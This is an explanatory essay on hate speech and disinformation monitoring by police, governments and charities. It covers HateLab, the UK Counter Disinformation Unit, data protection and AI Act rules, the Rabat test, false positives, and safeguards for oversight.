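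A simple rule may work as well as a monitor for deciding when to contact mosques. Hate crimes rose across the UK in the days after the Christchurch mosque attacks, and online and offline hate often peak around the same events. A police force could therefore contact mosques after any major attack on Muslims, or any attack by people claiming to act for Islam, without analysing tweets. A monitor is worth its cost for this purpose only if it identifies risks that officers would not expect from the news.

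### Matching the action to the evidence

An operator can choose an action by asking how strong the evidence is and how easily someone could undo a mistake.

| Action | Evidence that could justify it | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a targeted community and offer support | A rise in posts against the group, confirmed by reading a random sample | Easy |
| Publish a message against the abuse | The same, plus signs that the abuse has already spread widely | Fairly easy |
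| Reply to a hateful post | A person has read that post in context | An apology |
| Remove a post or an account | A person has found a breach of the platform's rules in the account's own posts | Restoring it after an appeal |
| Ban a group | Reviewers have found repeated breaches in samples from different months, and moderators who allow them | Difficult once members have left |
| Add patrols in an area | Local reports of threats or incidents, with the online rise only as support | Difficult if residents lose trust |

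A rise in hate across a city or a cluster can justify the first two actions without naming any individual. Acting against a particular person requires someone to read that person's posts first, because even a correct alert about a cluster does not show what each member wrote. In an emergency, such as a specific threat against a named mosque, the threat itself is the evidence, so there is no need to wait for a trend.

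### What is known about HateLab's warnings

Cardiff University says HateLab's dashboard was designed partly to pre-empt outbreaks of hate crime on the streets and to direct counterspeech at repeat perpetrators. The published accounts mostly describe how officials used its information and do not name a crime it helped to prevent. The police hub for online hate crime uses the dashboard to write intelligence reports for police, senior civil servants and MPs. The Academy of Social Sciences reports that a UK government department used the later version, HERO, to follow anti-migrant posts about the settlement of Ukrainian refugees, and that the data fed into national threat assessments. The most fully described case is the Welsh Government's search for hostility to the same refugees, which found none.

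Both institutions say the dashboard improved response times, support for victims and use of resources, but they give no figures for these benefits. The only number in Cardiff University's case study is the hub director's estimate that HateLab saved about £500,000 through the dashboard, data services and an evaluation. This appears to be the value of services that the hub did not have to buy. The case study relies on testimonials from users, and a national police adviser on hate crime was a co-investigator on two of the research projects. The case study cites no test of the dashboard's benefits by anyone outside the project.

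An outside team could test whether the warnings reduce incidents without delaying any of them by more than a week. Each time the monitor produced a warning about a city or county, a computer would decide at random whether to send it at once or a week later. The team would then compare the number of incidents during that week in the areas that had been warned and those that had not, using reports to charities as well as police records. With 200 warnings, half of them delayed, and an average of 20 incidents a week in each area, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall, if the counts varied only by chance. Real incidents come in bursts, so the trial would probably need more warnings. Warnings about threats to particular people or places would have to go out immediately and be excluded from the trial.

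## The ethics and law of acting on a warning

Even if a trial showed that a monitor's warnings prevent attacks, people would still disagree about whether police, governments and charities should analyse millions of posts to produce them.

### The case for acting early and the case against

Supporters of preventive use point first to victims who never call the police. Police records also leave out most verbal harassment, which is probably why the FBI counted far fewer anti-Asian incidents in 2020 than Stop AAPI Hate did. Monitoring can detect abuse before anyone reports it, so help can reach victims sooner. The UN's genocide prevention office lists hate speech as a warning sign in its 2014 framework for assessing the risk of atrocities, and it hopes that better monitoring will allow people to intervene before violence starts.

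Supporters also argue that aggregate data doesn't identify anyone. This is true of HateLab's charts, but Cardiff University also intended the dashboard to help direct counterspeech at repeat perpetrators, which requires identifying their accounts.

Osborne, in *Inside the dystopian ‘HateLab’ that’s surveilling social media*, an opinion article in the online magazine Spiked, objects to police and governments using HateLab's data, though not to people mocking or answering bigots. Osborne argues that "hate" is a subjective category that can stretch to cover support for Brexit or a belief in biological sex. The article gives no example of a post that HateLab wrongly flagged or of a person whom the police pursued because of the dashboard. However, HateLab's accounts of the dashboard give no error rates, so an outsider cannot rule out the bias that Osborne fears. An auditor could test for it by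 running the classifier on harmless posts for and against Brexit. With about 5,000 posts on each side, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% on one side and 0.5% on the other.

The best-documented case of what critics fear is Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), a government team that tracked false claims about COVID-19. Although it was not a hate speech monitor, it worked in a similar way, and its pandemic remit included false claims that targeted minorities. Staff and contractors searched public posts for keywords, reported trends to ministers and referred some posts to social media companies.

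### Public posts and consent

Molly Kingsley, who campaigned to keep schools open, learned that the CDU had logged a tweet calling school closures "unforgivable". "You don't expect, as a normal citizen, to be monitored," she said, according to Starkey's *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'* (2026). Defenders of the unit reply that it used only public posts.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A public body can rely on a task in the public interest, the ground a minister gave for the CDU in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. A charity or company can rely on a legitimate interest if it outweighs the interests of the people whose data it uses.

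The rules are stricter for data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, as data about hate speech often does. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, research with legal safeguards, or data that the person has "manifestly made public". The last exception covers only what people publish about themselves. If someone posts that a neighbour is gay, the operator needs another exception to store the post.

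Police in the EU follow a separate directive that allows them to use sensitive data only when strictly necessary. Governments must also follow human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that even public information can fall within private life when authorities systematically collect and store it. The CDU's monitoring was therefore not necessarily justified just because the posts were public.

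Collecting a post can also harm its author. UNOSAPG warns that people may see a message differently once the UN has labelled it as potential hate speech, which could lead to retaliation. The author may since have deleted the post or made the account private. Removing usernames is often not enough, because anyone can search for the post's exact wording.

Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, and those who post the most hate would probably refuse, so a monitor that relied on consent would undercount hate speech. Counting public posts without consent is reasonable if the operator publishes a notice explaining the monitoring, collects only the data needed for the count, and does not profile individuals.

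Even totals can expose people, however. Suppose a monitor reports how many accounts in a county posted hate, and withholds any figure below five.

| Place | Accounts that posted hate |
|---|---|
| Town A | 7 |
| Town B | 5 |
| Village C | Withheld |
| Whole county | 14 |

Anyone can subtract 7 and 5 from 14 and find that the village has two such accounts. In a village of 300 people, neighbours may guess whose they are. The operator has to withhold a second figure or combine the village's count with that of one of the towns.

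### Judging people by their contacts

People choose what they post, but they cannot control who follows or retweets them. An operator can use the network graph to help decide which posts a human reviewer should read first, but a user's contacts are not evidence of wrongdoing.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem offline in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties, had attended protests by a group some of whose members had committed crimes. British police recorded his attendance in a database on "domestic extremism", although he had no criminal convictions. The judges found that the police had violated his right to private life. They were especially concerned that the data revealed his political opinions and that the police had no fixed time limit for keeping it.

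Who someone follows can reveal similar information. In the earlier study of anti-Asian slurs, the popular accounts that people followed revealed their political views. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if it reveals such traits indirectly. The case concerned a rule that could make officials publish a partner's name, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A graph of follows is probably sensitive data too if the operator uses it to infer people's politics.

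The EU's directive for police also requires forces to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and other people, such as a suspect's contacts. A graph that gives every account the same kind of hate score does not make these distinctions, so an operator working for the police would have to record them separately.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

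In the earlier graph neural network example, Rosa's hate score rose because she followed Olga. If police used the new score to predict whether Rosa would commit a hate crime, they would break the law. If Olga had threatened to burn down a named mosque, police could legally use software to help investigate her because the threat is a fact linked to a crime.

The ban has gaps. It covers only predictions of crimes, and many slurs are legal, so it may not cover a tool that predicts who will post slurs. It does not apply in the UK, where the police hub for online hate crime uses HateLab's dashboard. The European Commission's guidelines treat predictions about places as generally outside the ban, so police can still forecast where hate crimes are likely. A system that uses contacts along with other evidence may avoid the ban, but the Act classes it as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems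 do not yet apply.

### Who decides what counts as hate

A government that monitors hate speech may be tempted to include hostility towards itself. Much of the pandemic hate that Uyheng and Carley found in the Philippines was aimed at politicians. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but this does not cover insulting a president.

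The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted at a UN meeting in Morocco in 2012, gives six factors for judging whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. The table shows how much a monitor can help assess each one.

| Factor | What a monitor can measure | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political context | A recent rise in posts against the group | Whether tension in the area is already high |
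| Status of the speaker | Followers and position in the graph | Authority offline, such as that of a preacher |
| Intent to incite an audience against a group | Almost nothing | Whether the speaker wants others to act |
| Content and form | Words and hate score | Irony, quotation and coded meaning |
| Extent of dissemination | Views and reposts | Whether it reached people likely to act |
| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | Little | Whether anyone is able and ready to attack |

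A classifier would give the sentence "Drive them out of our town", written about Muslims, the same score whether a preacher posted it to 500,000 followers on the night before a march or an anonymous account posted it to 12. The Rabat test could lead to opposite conclusions about the two posts. A hate score is therefore useful for finding posts to examine, but not for deciding whether they are crimes.

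The European Observatory of Online Hate cites the Rabat Plan as its guide to protecting free speech. The Observatory's definition of illegal hate speech covers race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin, but its word list also has a category for politics, which includes activism, and one for "untruth", which includes claims of a government cover-up. An activist who accuses a ministry of hiding deaths could therefore get a toxicity score without attacking any group.

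The Observatory processes data only on the instructions of clients, such as law enforcement agents. This makes it a "processor" in data protection law. The client is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and has most of the legal responsibility. A police force can therefore choose what to search for, and someone who wants to challenge a score has to find out which force ordered it. The Observatory can explain how its word list produced any score, but that does not help people who don't know they have been scored.

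The CDU is an example of how the boundary can be unclear even when the rules exclude politics. Storey (2025), the senior civil servant who oversaw it, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it dealt only with risks to public health, public safety and national security, and did not focus on criticism of government policy. Staff could not refer posts by parliamentarians or journalists to platforms. However, Storey also says the unit's remit from March 2020 included disinformation "targeting the UK's reputation", which a civil servant could easily read as covering criticism of the government.

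Carlo (2026), director of the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, submitted evidence that the CDU and its contractors had recorded lawful criticism. An entry from May 2020 described posts by the Conservative MP David Davis and others as "highly critical of the government". Davis had been questioning the model behind the first lockdown. A contractor's report on misinformation included a tweet that linked to a petition against vaccine passports on Parliament's website. According to Law Gazette, the government's counter-disinformation units also flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

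Both accounts could be true, because the unit may have followed its rule against referring MPs' posts to platforms and still recorded those posts in reports to ministers. The rule also did not cover campaigners or academics. The AI company Logically, working for the CDU, marked one of Carlo's tweets as a possible breach of Twitter's rules because the tweet compared vaccine passports with mandatory vaccination. A monitor of hate speech would need rules about which posts it may record and which it may refer to platforms.

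The US government has accused the monitors of censorship. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) describes how Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions in May 2025 for foreign officials the government held responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X, Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. They were a former EU commissioner, the heads of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), and two leaders of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent US resident and needed a court order to prevent his detention.

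The restrictions chilled research, much as critics say monitoring chills speech. Some members of the coalition that sued, which represents about 500 researchers and organisations, narrowed their work or stopped speaking in public. On 14 July 2026 the judge suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people for their views. According to the legal blog internetcases, the court accepted that the policy could legitimately be used against foreign officials with state power, but found that its use against private researchers and advocates substantially outweighed this legitimate use. The ruling is preliminary, and the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by one of the organisations that brought the case, lists a request to clarify the order as still undecided.

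The line between private research and state power is not always clear. Storey reports that the CDU paid GDI £114,274 in 2020 to track false claims about COVID-19. The contract had ended five years before the visa ban, and the court's account of the ban mentions only GDI's ratings of news sites. Even so, a charity that helps the police with monitoring should expect people to see it as part of the state and should publish its contracts.

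### Which uses the law allows

The next table applies these rules to the main uses of a monitor in the EU. National laws can add stricter rules.

| Use | Data protection law | Rabat test | AI Act's ban on predicting crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish totals by target group and region | Allowed without consent, with a legal ground and safeguards | Not needed, because nobody loses the right to speak | Does not apply |
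| Forecast which areas may have more hate crime | Allowed on similar terms | Not needed | Generally does not apply to places |
| Refer a post to a platform | Needs a legal ground for sharing the author's data | Platforms can remove lawful posts under their own rules | Does not apply |
| Prosecute the author of a post | Police must show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary | A high threshold on all six factors | Does not apply if the case rests on the post |
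| Rank people by their risk of offending | Very hard to justify for people who are not suspects | Cannot justify it, because a predicted crime is not speech | Banned if based solely on profiling |

Referring a post to a platform is the use of a warning most open to abuse by governments. The CDU had "trusted flagger" status, so the main platforms gave priority to its referrals. Storey stresses that the platforms made the final decision. Carlo objects that a government can use referrals to get lawful speech removed without a court. A platform that fears new regulation may find it hard to refuse. A police force can meet this objection by asking platforms to remove only posts that a trained person has judged illegal, and by publishing how many requests it makes.

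Responding to a warning does not always require restricting anyone. In early 2020, false claims that 5G caused COVID-19 led people to damage phone masts. The government's team worked with platforms to update their policies, but it also set up a page of facts, which Twitter showed to people who searched for 5G and the virus.

### Who pays for false positives

The operator of a monitor benefits from its correct alerts, but its mistakes mostly harm other people. If the monitor publishes only totals, the mistakes harm groups whose language the classifier mislabels, because these groups appear more hateful than they are. If it stores flags on accounts, the mistakes harm individuals who are wrongly flagged.

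A flag can harm someone even if no further action follows. In 2019 a Humberside police officer visited Harry Miller's workplace after a complaint about his tweets on transgender issues. The police had recorded the tweets as a "non-crime hate incident", although he had broken no law. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the national guidance on recording such incidents violated the right to freedom of expression, partly because fear of being recorded could stop people from expressing lawful opinions. A police force that stored every account flagged by a hate speech monitor could have the same effect on many more people.

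People cannot object to a record they don't know about. Carlo reports that the CDU did not tell people it had recorded their posts. To find out, they had to make subject access requests, using their right to a copy of their personal data. Even these requests did not always reveal the records. Logically gave Carlo a report that contained one of her tweets, but the government department that had received the report did not.

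The operator can take on much of the burden of wrong flags by having people check every flag before anyone acts on it. The monitor in the earlier audit example flagged 6,500 posts a month, of which 4,225 (65%) were flagged wrongly. At 30 seconds per post, one person could check them all in about 54 hours. If the reviewer mistakenly confirmed 5% of the wrong flags, about 211 would remain. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut this to about 11 if the two made mistakes independently. Reviewers who do not know a dialect are likely to make the same mistakes, so the people affected also need a way to appeal.

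With some exceptions, the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A decision still counts as solely automated if a reviewer approves every flag without reading the post.

### When the emergency ends

The CDU began as a temporary team and became permanent during 2020. According to Storey, the government designed it for periods of high risk, such as elections, and activated it on 5 March 2020 for the pandemic. The CDU bought its first outside monitoring without a competition because of "extreme urgency", then signed contracts with Logically worth about £1.9 million in total between January 2021 and August 2023. When those ended, it hired a different supplier.

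The unit's staff began to combine their rules into a single compliance policy in autumn 2021 and finished it in March 2023, three years after the pandemic work began. The unit had no regulator of its own, although data protection law applied to it. Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) reports that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained of an "erosion of oversight" in December 2022 because the government would not let it examine the unit. Big Brother Watch made at least 20 information requests about the unit, and officials rejected 19 of them in full.

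The government could argue that the threat did not end with the pandemic, but that is an argument for a new mandate, with its own limits and debate in Parliament, rather than for continuing the old one. The unit's attention moved to Russia, and in March 2022 it reported a tweet in which the Russian Embassy claimed that victims of an attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol were actors. Twitter removed the tweet. A standing team can respond to such events faster than a new one.

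Hate speech monitors face the same pressure. A committee of the Welsh Parliament has called for real-time monitoring of false information online as part of its proposals on social cohesion, according to Nation.Cymru. A hate speech dashboard could do this with a new list of search terms, and nobody outside the organisation running it would notice the change.

In November 2023 the government renamed the CDU the National Security Online Information Team. Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth Exposed* reports that the unit's "censorship" fell by 95% after the group's campaign began that year. The campaign may have contributed, but the government had been winding down its pandemic work, so the unit would have had fewer posts to refer anyway.

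The official findings are more favourable to the unit. According to Starkey, the *Module 4 Report* (2026) on vaccines, published in April by the inquiry's chair, Hallett, found "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" about monitoring vaccine-related material online, and concluded that the unit's work was "lawful, necessary and proportionate". Storey uses the same three words for the test that staff had to apply, so the inquiry may have been describing the rule rather than confirming that staff always followed it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found no evidence that the unit had misused data. Big Brother Watch's *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) complains that the report left out Carlo's evidence. Monitoring can be lawful in principle and still collect too much, so the inquiry should have responded to the examples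 in that evidence.

### Safeguards a reviewer can check

A promise to respect privacy is hard to verify. The reviewer of a monitor can ask for specific evidence instead.

| Safeguard | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | The smallest number of accounts behind any published figure, and a list of people who can open single posts | Reports with usernames or searchable quotations |
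| Deletion dates | The date of the oldest stored post, including contractors' copies | Posts older than the policy allows |
| Published error rates | Results for each language and dialect, with the test date | Scores from a competition or another platform |
| Appeal | The number of people told about a flag, of appeals and of reversals | No appeals because nobody knew |
| Outside audit | The auditor's contract and access to search terms and logs | The operator chooses which posts the auditor sees |
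| Expiry date | The latest decision to renew the monitor, with reasons | Renewal for a new topic without a new decision |

Deleting a user's data requires extra care when a monitor uses a graph, because her neighbours' scores also contain information derived from it. Besides deleting her posts, the operator has to remove her edges and delete or recalculate her neighbours' scores.

Deletion can also conflict with accountability. The CDU's policy was to keep personal data for no more than two years, but the Covid-19 Inquiry required the government to preserve evidence, so some of the data will remain until at least 2027. The Welsh Government has the opposite problem, a lack of records. Its free access to HateLab's dashboard ran from April 2021 to October 2022, according to its *Complaint in respect of ATISN 26695* (2026). Its *ATISN 26756* (2026) confirms that officials hold none of their search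 terms or saved results, so nobody can use them to check whether the searches for hostility to Ukrainian refugees would have found it.

An operator can avoid both problems by keeping different records for different periods. Search terms, classifier versions, daily totals and the reasons for each decision usually contain little personal data and can be kept for years. The operator should delete posts and account scores after a short period, except for the small protected sample needed to check the classifier.

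UNOSAPG recommends as much openness as possible, but warns that too much detail could help users avoid detection. The operator could therefore give the auditor the full list of search terms immediately and publish it after six months. Budgets, staff numbers and the number of posts referred to platforms would not help anyone evade detection, so there is little reason to keep them secret. The CDU refused to release its budget and staffing until the Information Commissioner intervened.

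Reviewers can also test a monitor from outside. They could ask 20 volunteers who often post about the monitored topics to send subject access requests to the operator and its contractors, then compare the replies. If a contractor returns a post that the operator says it does not have, as happened to Carlo, the operator does not know what data it holds about people.
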